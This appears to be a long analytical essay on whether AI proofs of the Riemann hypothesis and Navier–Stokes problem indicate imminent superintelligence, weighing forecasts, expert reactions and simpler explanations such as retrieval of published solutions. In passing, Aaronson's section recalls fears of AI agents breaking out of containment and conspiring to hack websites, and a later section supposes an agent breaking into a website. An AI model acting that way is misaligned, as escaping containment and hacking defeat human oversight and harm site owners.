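Anyone who picks out the most impressive AI result of a year is choosing after the event. Suppose a specialist system has a one in five chance of solving each of ten famous open problems, independently of the others. It has about an 89% chance of solving at least one, and that success will be in the news. Its chance of solving one particular problem, chosen beforehand, is only 20%.

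This is why it matters to Yudkowsky that people had picked out the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says it had been the obvious canary for "the last three decades". He is answering a real worry, which is that AI solves whichever problems happen to suit it. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, according to the statement that Willison reproduces. The company announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes, as one would expect if the worry is right.

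Yudkowsky's post gives no examples of people who had named the Riemann hypothesis. A well-known earlier mention is in Bostrom's 2014 book. According to Understanding AI, Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. Bostrom's machine must already be vastly superhuman, since it can take the solar system apart. The real proof took about six weeks and needed no computing on that scale. Bostrom's example illustrates what a machine might do in pursuit of a goal, and any other very hard mathematical problem would work just as well, so it doesn't show that a machine able to prove the hypothesis must be dangerous.

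Other early statements were broader. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a forum post about the Mathematical Olympiad, treated beating humans at mathematics in general as the last fundamental hurdle for AI. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and other sceptics would have named the Millennium problems as a group. If the group was the warning sign, it came in September with Navier–Stokes, but the worry about selection applies again because any of several problems would have counted.

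Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, has also called mathematics the canary in the coal mine, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. But he told the BBC this in December, after the proof, so his remark isn't evidence of what people were saying before it. Yudkowsky may well be right about three decades of conversation among people who worry about AI, but for now the only evidence for that claim is his word.

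In March 2026, before the proof, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure" a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude supplied one or the other, which would be highly original, though within mathematics.

Even if everyone had named the Riemann hypothesis in 1996, this would only rule out luck in the choice of problem. To treat an AI's proof of it as a warning of superintelligence, we also need a reason to think that a system that can prove it is close to being able to do most other things.

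### What the missed forecasts show

Yudkowsky also points out that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. That date comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Mowshowitz notes that the forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July. He thinks 2035 slightly overstates the forecasters' mistake, because many users don't update their old predictions. They probably expected the proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026.

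Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz says its biggest mistake was overlooking the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

Tao's prediction was even further out. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he guessed in October that AI companies were devoting everything they had to the problem. He still expected no solution before 2050, and then only from people working with a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics.

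The superforecasters made a much smaller error when they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Some forecasts look worse than they were because the questions had conditions unrelated to AI's ability. Before any of these proofs, a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median was about 20% in both groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. But a problem counted as solved only once the Clay institute had accepted the solution, at least two years after publication. Because of this requirement, Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 2% for 2027. He gave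 40% for 2030. His 2% may still turn out to be a good forecast, because even if a journal published the Riemann proof tomorrow, the institute could not accept it before December 2028.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. To qualify, a result must be published in a peer-reviewed journal and the AI must have worked independently, so Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof might disqualify that proof.

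Some people were much less surprised. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and the press later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. Another company solved that problem close to the date he gave. In November 2025, Metaculus users answering a question posed by isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that the next solution to a Millennium problem would come from AI. In September 2026 the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted, in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, that most of the remaining five would be solved within five to ten years.

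Mathematicians had taken over fifty years to prove that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu. Výsledek naznačuje, jak může brzy vypadat věda* reported that Claude's August result raised this to 67.2% within a few weeks. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reported that OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker "quasi-Riemann" statement. Neither result proved the full Riemann hypothesis, but a forecaster who followed the news had reason to expect a full proof sooner.

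A predicted date for a proof depends on guesses about how capable AI will be in general, how well mathematics suits it, how hard the problem is, and how much money and expert time someone will spend on it. Only an underestimate of general capability would mean that forecasts for medicine or engineering are also too late. Hassabis, who was close to the work, predicted better than the crowd. That could be because outsiders underestimated the effort going into mathematics, but it fits equally well with insiders having a better view of AI as a whole.

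Tao's mistaken prediction is just as ambiguous. He expected a proof to need a new kind of AI, but Alpöge used a version of Claude. Either existing models were more capable than Tao thought, or the problem required less capability. People will be better able to judge which is true once they understand the proof. Tao said afterwards that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, and he compared the method to strip-mining.

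Writing down beforehand what a surprise would mean helps people avoid reading too much or too little into it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this for an earlier surprise. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a forum post from early 2022, he put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at less than 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. After the gold-medal scores of July 2025, Christiano confirmed that a related prediction market should resolve as yes, according to a comment under the post.

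Christiano had written that a gold medal would be "significant direct evidence" that powerful AI was coming sooner. It might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. He said he would raise his estimate less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem (usually the sixth, which OpenAI's model left blank). He also thought the outcome wouldn't reveal much about "deep facts about intelligence", because his forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

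By this estimate, Olympiad gold was only a little evidence about AI in general. Christiano gave no figure for solving a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, which could reasonably count for more.

Bettors changed their expectations much more within mathematics. The week after the proof, a real-money market put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 at over 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. (P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether a computer can quickly answer every question whose answer it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. A surprise about one Millennium problem is at least good evidence about the next, since the same models and companies will be working on it.

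### Enriched uranium and tasks that have a test

Yudkowsky compares the process that led to the proof to uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Centrifuges raise the proportion slightly at each stage and feed the output to the next, so a plant that has reached 15% can reach 90% by repeating the process. Most of the work is already done at 15%, because the early stages have removed most of the unwanted material.

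Yudkowsky worries that the process line "may generalize", so that whoever owns it could later make something that threatens human survival. He concedes that the company's product is "not immediately deadly", and he doesn't say that Claude is superintelligent. He gives no date because he thinks the timing is unpredictable.

But 15% and 90% uranium enrichment are points on the same scale, and physicists know what happens at the top of it. Nobody has found such a scale for AI. A system could keep getting better at proving theorems without getting any closer to running a government department. The comparison helps explain how a dangerous process can produce something harmless, but it can't show that this process is dangerous. Yudkowsky bases that conclusion on his claim that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

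The claim has a plausible mechanism, since training with verifiable rewards is not specific to mathematics. A model rewarded for passing software tests gets better at programming, and a model rewarded for designing small language models that learn quickly gets better at designing language models. An improved model might then find the next improvement sooner.

But some tests take much more time and money than others. A computer can check a proof conclusively in hours or less. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new method helps, which can take weeks and a great deal of money. A model can learn from millions of quick, cheap tests, but hardly from a few dozen slow, expensive ones. So AI could improve far more slowly at AI research than it did at mathematics, even if AI research is testable in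 Yudkowsky's sense.

"The methods used" also included Alpöge's guidance. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats the mathematician Steven Strogatz's description of Alpöge and the AI as a "very skilled AI jockey" on a very fast horse. If a result like this needs an expert to choose the direction, the same method applied to AI research would give researchers a powerful assistant, but they would still limit the pace. Many of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, so a model can sometimes work without an expert guiding it, though on smaller problems.

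Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, goes further than Yudkowsky. In a post described in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he called the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and argued that AI research is less demanding, so models can already automate it. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 began to do very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for teenagers whose hardest problems, he says, take more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business tasks. But o3 still couldn't do those tasks. Over the next two years, developers added the missing knowledge and practical skills, and models became strong at programming and cybersecurity. In his view, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" now separate AI from the best humans in every field.

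The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) makes a milder version of the same judgement in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writing that AI has overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult" of their mental endeavours.

Wang's argument works only if all intellectual tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that can do the hardest can do all the others. A great number theorist can't simply take over a hospital or an army, which suggests that they don't. Wang can answer that the number theorist lacks only know-how, which a machine can acquire faster than a person. That fairly describes what happened with programming, but programs, much like mathematical results, can be tested automatically with little effort.

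"Experimentation" may also matter more than its place at the end of his list suggests. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will advance fastest in purely deductive fields, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that physics is safer because in the end only an experiment can decide between theories that are all mathematically possible. The article mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens trying to make a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed.

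AI research is somewhere between mathematics and experimental science. Researchers usually can't deduce that a training method will work, so they have to test it, as a chemist would. But their experiments run on computers and don't require growing cells or recruiting patients, so an agent can set one up, run it and read the result on its own. This makes AI research more likely to be automated than most experimental science, but it doesn't make AI research easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis in every important respect.

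### Aaronson on keeping to old thresholds

On 15 September, a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson made an argument that depends much less on how AI works. He writes that twenty years ago, he and most of his colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over the world without warning. They said that AI agents would first break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and that AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. They thought the time to panic would be when these signs appeared.

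Aaronson thinks both things have now happened. As a test, he imagines sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and asks whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of a Singularity, a runaway transformation of the world by AI. He answers yes, and doesn't let himself take that answer back. He admits that he still unloads his own dishwasher, and says the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

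He objects to people who respond to each new feat by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and then name another feat as the real test. People who always do this can never be proved wrong, so they can't learn anything from events. Anyone who said in 2006 that the time to panic would be when an AI solved a Millennium problem was implying that a merely specialized machine would be very unlikely to solve one. If they later decide that such a machine was quite likely to solve one, only because an AI has done it, they are ignoring the evidence.

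A good reply is that the threshold was a mistake. In 2006 nobody had seen a machine that could discuss any subject and write advanced proofs but still fail at simple tasks, so it was natural to assume that whatever solved a Millennium problem would have something like a whole human mind. Experience with language models has since given people reasons to doubt this, and some of them said so before the proofs appeared.

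Mayland is an example. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can excel at what people find hard and be terrible at what people find easy. He tried not to assume that a problem was hard for AI because it seemed extremely hard to him. He had therefore lowered his estimate of what a Millennium solution requires before there was one, so Aaronson's complaint doesn't apply to him, though it does apply to people who thought of the paradox only afterward.

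The old thresholds may not have been meant seriously. Aaronson is reconstructing the sort of thing "many of us would say", and people who say "wake me up when that happens" are usually dismissing a subject rather than proposing a test. But if the sceptics of 2006 gave little thought to what would alarm them, they probably gave little thought to why they weren't already alarmed. Having found that their threshold was wrong, they have no good reason to return to the confidence that came with it. Aaronson himself now says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he was wrong.

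On the day OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, guessed that a model capable of this "will be capable of doing lots of other things", according to Mint. He added that he didn't want to say it was all over, but he certainly didn't want to say it wasn't.

He had just been talking about the "flickering dream" that people still have a role in mathematics, so the other things he meant may well be other mathematics, and what may be over is the work of human mathematicians. On that reading, the October release and then the Riemann proof soon showed that he was largely right. Neither tests the broader prediction about AI in general that his words could also be read as making.

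In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) cited AI's success in mathematics as a reason he had changed his mind about whether language models could compete with the best human forecasters on political and social questions. A year earlier he had doubted they could, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights of their own near the frontier of human knowledge. He wrote that this was clearly no longer true now that they were solving important open problems.

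De Neufville also had more direct evidence that AI could forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. (De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents.) The mathematics removed a general objection to language models, that they couldn't have original ideas, but people still had to score the models' forecasts of elections and wars to find out whether they could predict them.

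## The case that mathematical success is a specialist achievement

Three days after OpenAI published its October results, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) asked in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* whether they meant that superintelligence was near, and answered, "No. Not even close." He accepted the results and called them an achievement, but argued that mathematics is a special case, so AI could become extremely good at it without getting much closer to doing anything else.

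### Mathematics as a closed domain

Frank compares mathematics to chess. The rules of chess determine which moves are allowed, as the rules of logic do for steps in a proof, so a machine can do all the work in either without looking at the world. He concludes that mathematics was always going to be susceptible to machines that are good at applying formal rules step by step. The other sciences are different because nobody can derive a mountain or a society from axioms. Scientists have to observe that such things exist, then learn about them from experiments whose results they can't work out beforehand.

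Chess and mathematics also both let a computer check the outcome. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules settle who won each one, and Lean can judge attempted proofs in a similar way. In June 2026 a working group of mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Next Web, the declaration argues that technology companies are attracted to mathematics because computers can check formal proofs automatically. If so, mathematics should be one of the first fields where a specialist system succeeds.

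The weak point in Frank's comparison is the idea that finding a proof is a matter of following rules. The rules of logic determine which steps are allowed, but not which one to take. To show that no finite list of primes is complete, Euclid multiplied all the primes on the list and added 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The rules would also have allowed him to add 17, but that wouldn't have worked for every list. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, whereas a proof has infinitely many possible next steps, because its author can introduce a new object or definition at any point.

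Programs that apply formal rules step by step have existed since the 1950s. One of their best-known successes came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of searching. The conjecture is that three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"). It takes only a few symbols to state and has a fairly short proof, which made it a good target for this kind of search. No such program came close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. If following rules were enough for hard mathematics, these programs should have proved much harder theorems after sixty years of faster computers.

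Timothy Gowers's group in Cambridge has been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that language models can now clearly prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work. He says the group has had to accept the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in which general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Gowers had always thought this might happen, but the speed surprised him.

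Frank's description fits Lean better than it fits Claude. Hindustan Times similarly describes modern AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker as an older, hyper-literal kind of program. No rule of logic determined Claude's choice of √*X* links for the chain of theta lifts.

It is harder to judge how original the ideas were. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof relied on many ideas people had already toyed with, but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, the full Riemann proof looked completely different to him. In August, before either proof, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* said that AI had not yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to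 solve a problem. In The Algorithmic Bridge's view, Claude used a lot of existing mathematics without inventing a new kind. That may be right, but hardly anyone yet understands the proof well enough to judge.

Even clear originality wouldn't refute Frank's conclusion. The August essay counts choosing a good direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, and it says the same abilities led to AI's successes at Go and protein folding. But the systems behind those successes were specialists. So Frank is wrong that proving theorems is just rule-following, but he could still be right that the results reveal little about AI's other abilities, because mathematical work is easy to check and needs no experiments.

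Frank's point about experiments is weaker than it looks, because neither AI nor people can anticipate what a new experiment will show. The need for experiments slows down whoever is doing the science, but it is no reason to expect AI to stay worse than biologists. He has a better argument that someone has to live in the physical and social world to know what its problems are, and that present AI is bad at this kind of understanding. Only testing AI on such problems can settle whether he is right about its present ability.

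### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet made a more general argument in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), when he was an engineer at Google. He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and sums in his full definition, it looks roughly like this:

$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\;\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

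Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those it prepared for. A table that listed the best move in every possible chess position would play perfectly, but its priors would be enormous and its generalisation difficulty zero, so it would have no intelligence. A developer with unlimited data can approach the same result by training. In The Verge's interview *Why video games and board games aren't a good measure of AI* (2019), Chollet advises researchers to look past games and study people's ability to generalise and adapt.

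LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers is an example of this argument. In the same post, which NDTV quotes, he told Musk that his company has "billions of hours of training data". One user replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. Chollet's formula would count those years, which come to about 100,000 waking hours. A billion hours is 50 million times as much as 20 hours of driving practice, but only 10,000 times as much as the teenager's waking hours. Even after this correction, the machine still looks like a very slow learner. The correction also leaves out whatever evolution built into the teenager's brain, which nobody knows how to express in hours.

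Chollet's definition counts knowledge and practice. He mentions computing cost as another kind of efficiency that one could measure, but leaves it out. Most of the several million dollars spent on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof therefore falls outside the definition, because it paid for the search after the model was trained. To apply his argument to the proof, we would need to know how much mathematics the model had practised on, and companies rarely publish that.

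The search wasn't obviously wasteful by human standards either. Ten thousand agents running for all 88 hours would have used 880,000 agent-hours. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the search took at most about 11 careers' worth of time. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, but specialists have probably spent more time than that on Navier–Stokes without solving it.

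Some successes already cost far less. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem, with the main idea coming from the model. But a falling price for hard proofs wouldn't by itself answer Chollet's argument. Cheaper chips would leave a model's intelligence in his sense unchanged, and more training on mathematics might too, because it can make each proof cheaper by adding to the experience that his measure divides by. A model would clearly be more intelligent only if it reached the same skill with less preparation.

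Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tried to measure general ability separately from skill at familiar tasks. They tested whether language models could abstract the key features of data and use them to predict and generate short sequences. Nautilus reports that some newer models did worse than older ones, although models had been getting better at mathematics. This fits Chollet's view that a model can gain skill without gaining intelligence. But the test predates the models that produced the autumn's proofs. Zenil also defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, which is different from exceeding people in nearly all domains.

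The best reply to Chollet is that Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, regardless of how much training a system needed. Suppose a company could train a model to superhuman skill at any one occupation for $100 million. Covering a thousand occupations would cost $100 billion, or $10 billion if the price fell tenfold. The result could outperform people at most existing work while still being a slow learner by Chollet's measure. It would do badly at new problems it hadn't been trained for, such as an unfamiliar disease, which a person might still learn to handle faster. Chollet gives good reasons not to infer general ability from one expensively acquired skill, but he doesn't show that developers can't keep training models in new skills until few are left.

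### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The winners range from Pierre Deligne (1978) to Yu Deng (2026), according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, according to a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

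The signatories wrote that the real goal is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the ground from which new ideas grow. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, makes the point by saying that dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the air is very different from climbing it.

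This view of mathematics is older than language models. In a 1994 essay quoted by The New Indian Express, the Fields medallist William Thurston said mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". For most of history, nobody had to choose between proofs and understanding, because checking a proof meant following its reasoning. The Leiden Declaration still lists both certainty and understanding among the things proofs provide.

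AI has separated proving a result from understanding it. According to an unsigned transcript of a talk by Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, people who solve a problem naturally record where they got stuck, cite earlier papers and learn from their failures, so mathematicians never needed to list these as goals. An AI can deliver the proof they asked for without any of the rest. Hindustan Times quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

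The Riemann proof is the most extreme case so far. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", The Algorithmic Bridge reports. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled". Brian Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Conrad isn't a disinterested critic, because he supervised the doctoral thesis of Masullo, who wrote the rival draft, according to a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* But Alpöge himself admits that he didn't fully understand the proof.

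James Maynard was "super excited", according to International Business Times, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, so mathematicians wanted to know why it was true. Calegari defended Alpöge using Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

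Tao expects the proof to take time to digest. Digesting a proof means finding the few ideas that make it work, removing anything unnecessary and connecting the rest to what people already know. Calegari considers this the main task and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

Some mathematicians disagree with the letter's account of their subject. Gowers didn't sign it because he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He places himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can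 fully absorb, and mathematicians build on it anyway.

Nearly all of this is about the value of mathematics. The signatories aren't claiming that AI is too weak to threaten their field. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao, for years a public optimist about AI in mathematics, has become more worried. He worries that companies are racing to build "extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies" whatever their value to society. He hasn't concluded that their systems are less capable than they seem.

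Frank quotes the letter in an essay arguing that superintelligence isn't close, but the letter doesn't support his argument. A proof that no human can follow could easily come from a superintelligence, or from a specialist that stumbled through millions of lines until something compiled. People's failure to understand the proof is about equally likely in either case, so it hardly changes the odds that the system is superintelligent.

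It would matter more if the AI itself didn't understand the proof. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich who also wrote for Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but won't understand them. We can at least look for things that understanding makes possible, such as simplifying an argument. Claude simplified one, under the direction of a team at Anthropic, when it wrote the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, so AI can digest proofs too.

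There is less evidence that AI can ask good questions. The Algorithmic Bridge remarks that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't make one Riemann", because Riemann had to think of it. People also chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that the scarce skill will be judging which questions and answers matter. An AI that could answer any mathematical question but never pose a good one wouldn't be superhuman in every part of mathematics, let alone at everything else. But companies have mostly directed their models at famous open problems, so the lack of good new questions may partly reflect what people asked for.

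### Hard for people, easy for machines

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis impresses people because they failed to find one for 167 years, but that failure is evidence of how hard the problem is for people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests about as well as an adult, while engineers found it extremely difficult to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Mayland kept this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, in mind when he made his forecasts.

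His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die, so human brains do both very well and without noticeable effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and our brains do it slowly and with conscious effort. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers feels far harder than picking up a cup, although it needs much less computation. People might likewise overestimate how hard mathematical research is because their brains are poorly suited to it.

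Alpöge has said something similar about his own theorem. Hindustan Times quotes him as writing that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", and that if it is hard to prove, mathematicians' way of setting things up is "just dumb at the moment". If a short proof turns up, Alexandr Wang's claim that AI has already managed the most demanding intellectual task will look much weaker.

LeCun relies on the same paradox when he says that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and adds "let's not talk about cats". This is a convincing answer to Musk, though some users replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. And Bostrom's definition is about cognitive performance, so a machine might meet it without a cat's agility.

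Moravec's paradox is much less useful against the claim that superintelligence is near. If a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, then a machine's failure at something people find easy doesn't show that it is far from doing something they find hard. AI might design drugs or run a company well before it can clear a table. Anyone who uses the paradox to dismiss the Riemann proof should therefore be equally careful about taking comfort from AI's failure to plan a wedding. The list of things machines can't do has also changed since Moravec's time. Telling a cup from a chair in a photograph used to be a standard example, and ordinary software now does it.

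### Ability and power over the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an argument that would hold even if AI's mathematical skill did carry over to other work. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today have much the same brains as people a thousand years ago but far more power, because of their tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions. A machine that is better at thinking therefore doesn't automatically gain power over people who have all of these and can also use AI.

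Narayanan and Kapoor also separate the invention of a method from its effects. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change the way they work. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence of safety.

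Mathematics avoids most of these delays. Nobody needed permission to compile Alpöge's files, and the Lean community certified the result within a day. A new drug, by contrast, has to go through trials in people. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so if nobody can explain an answer in those fields, no software can certify it. If mathematics is one of the easiest fields for AI to enter, AI's speed there is a poor guide to how quickly it will change other fields.

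Wang's list of what AI still lacks (know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation) includes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) quotes Wang's conclusion that AI will probably become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field". He treats the list as what remains after the difficult part, but on the normal-technology view it is most of the work. Some know-how isn't written down anywhere, and people acquire it only by working for years alongside others who already have it.

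Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the difficulty is that the world is unpredictable. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were probably level with skilled forecasters, which is consistent with this prediction. A large and lasting lead for AI would contradict it.

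Their argument is about how quickly AI will change the world, so a system could meet Bostrom's definition years before it had much effect. The argument is also strongest where somebody has to agree to use the technology. It applies less to an AI company, which can simply decide to have its models help design the next ones, or to an agent that breaks into a website, which doesn't need the website's owners to adopt it.

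## Simpler explanations for mathematical results

Several AI successes in mathematics turned out to need much less ability than people first thought, so it isn't always safe to assume, as Frank and the Fields medallists do, that AI really did the mathematics. Five mechanisms explain most of these cases. Each gives a system far from superintelligence a fair chance of producing an impressive result, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

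### Finding an answer already in print

A model that can search the internet may find a published solution to a problem that its users believe is open. If nobody checks the literature, the solution looks like the model's own discovery.

This mistake is easy to make with Paul Erdős's problems because he scattered more than a thousand of them across many papers. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. By 31 October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025) explains that "open" meant, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician had searched for a published solution without finding one.

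That October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made partial progress on another 11. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke had written only that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that they had all been open for decades. Bloom called Weil's post, which soon disappeared, "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that had already solved the problems.

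Google DeepMind then ran a much larger test. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave the company's Gemini model 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Software first screened the answers, and human experts judged the 200 candidates that remained:

| Experts' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misread or flawed version of the problem | 50 |
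| Correct, with a solution already in print | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The number of new solutions has kept falling. A few days after publication, Feng and colleagues issued a revision that reclassified one solution as a rediscovery, which reduced the count to five. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, puts it at four, and it could fall again if someone finds an older solution to one of those problems.

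*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include literature searches as well as proofs, and nobody knows how many of the 700 were really open. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

People who know the field can check for retrieval by searching the literature thoroughly, but they may miss an old solution that uses different terms or appeared in an unlikely place. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team. In October 2026 *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a group theory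 question because the answer was already in the literature. An unnoticed solution is much less likely for a famous problem, because so many people would have recognised it.

### Answering an easier question

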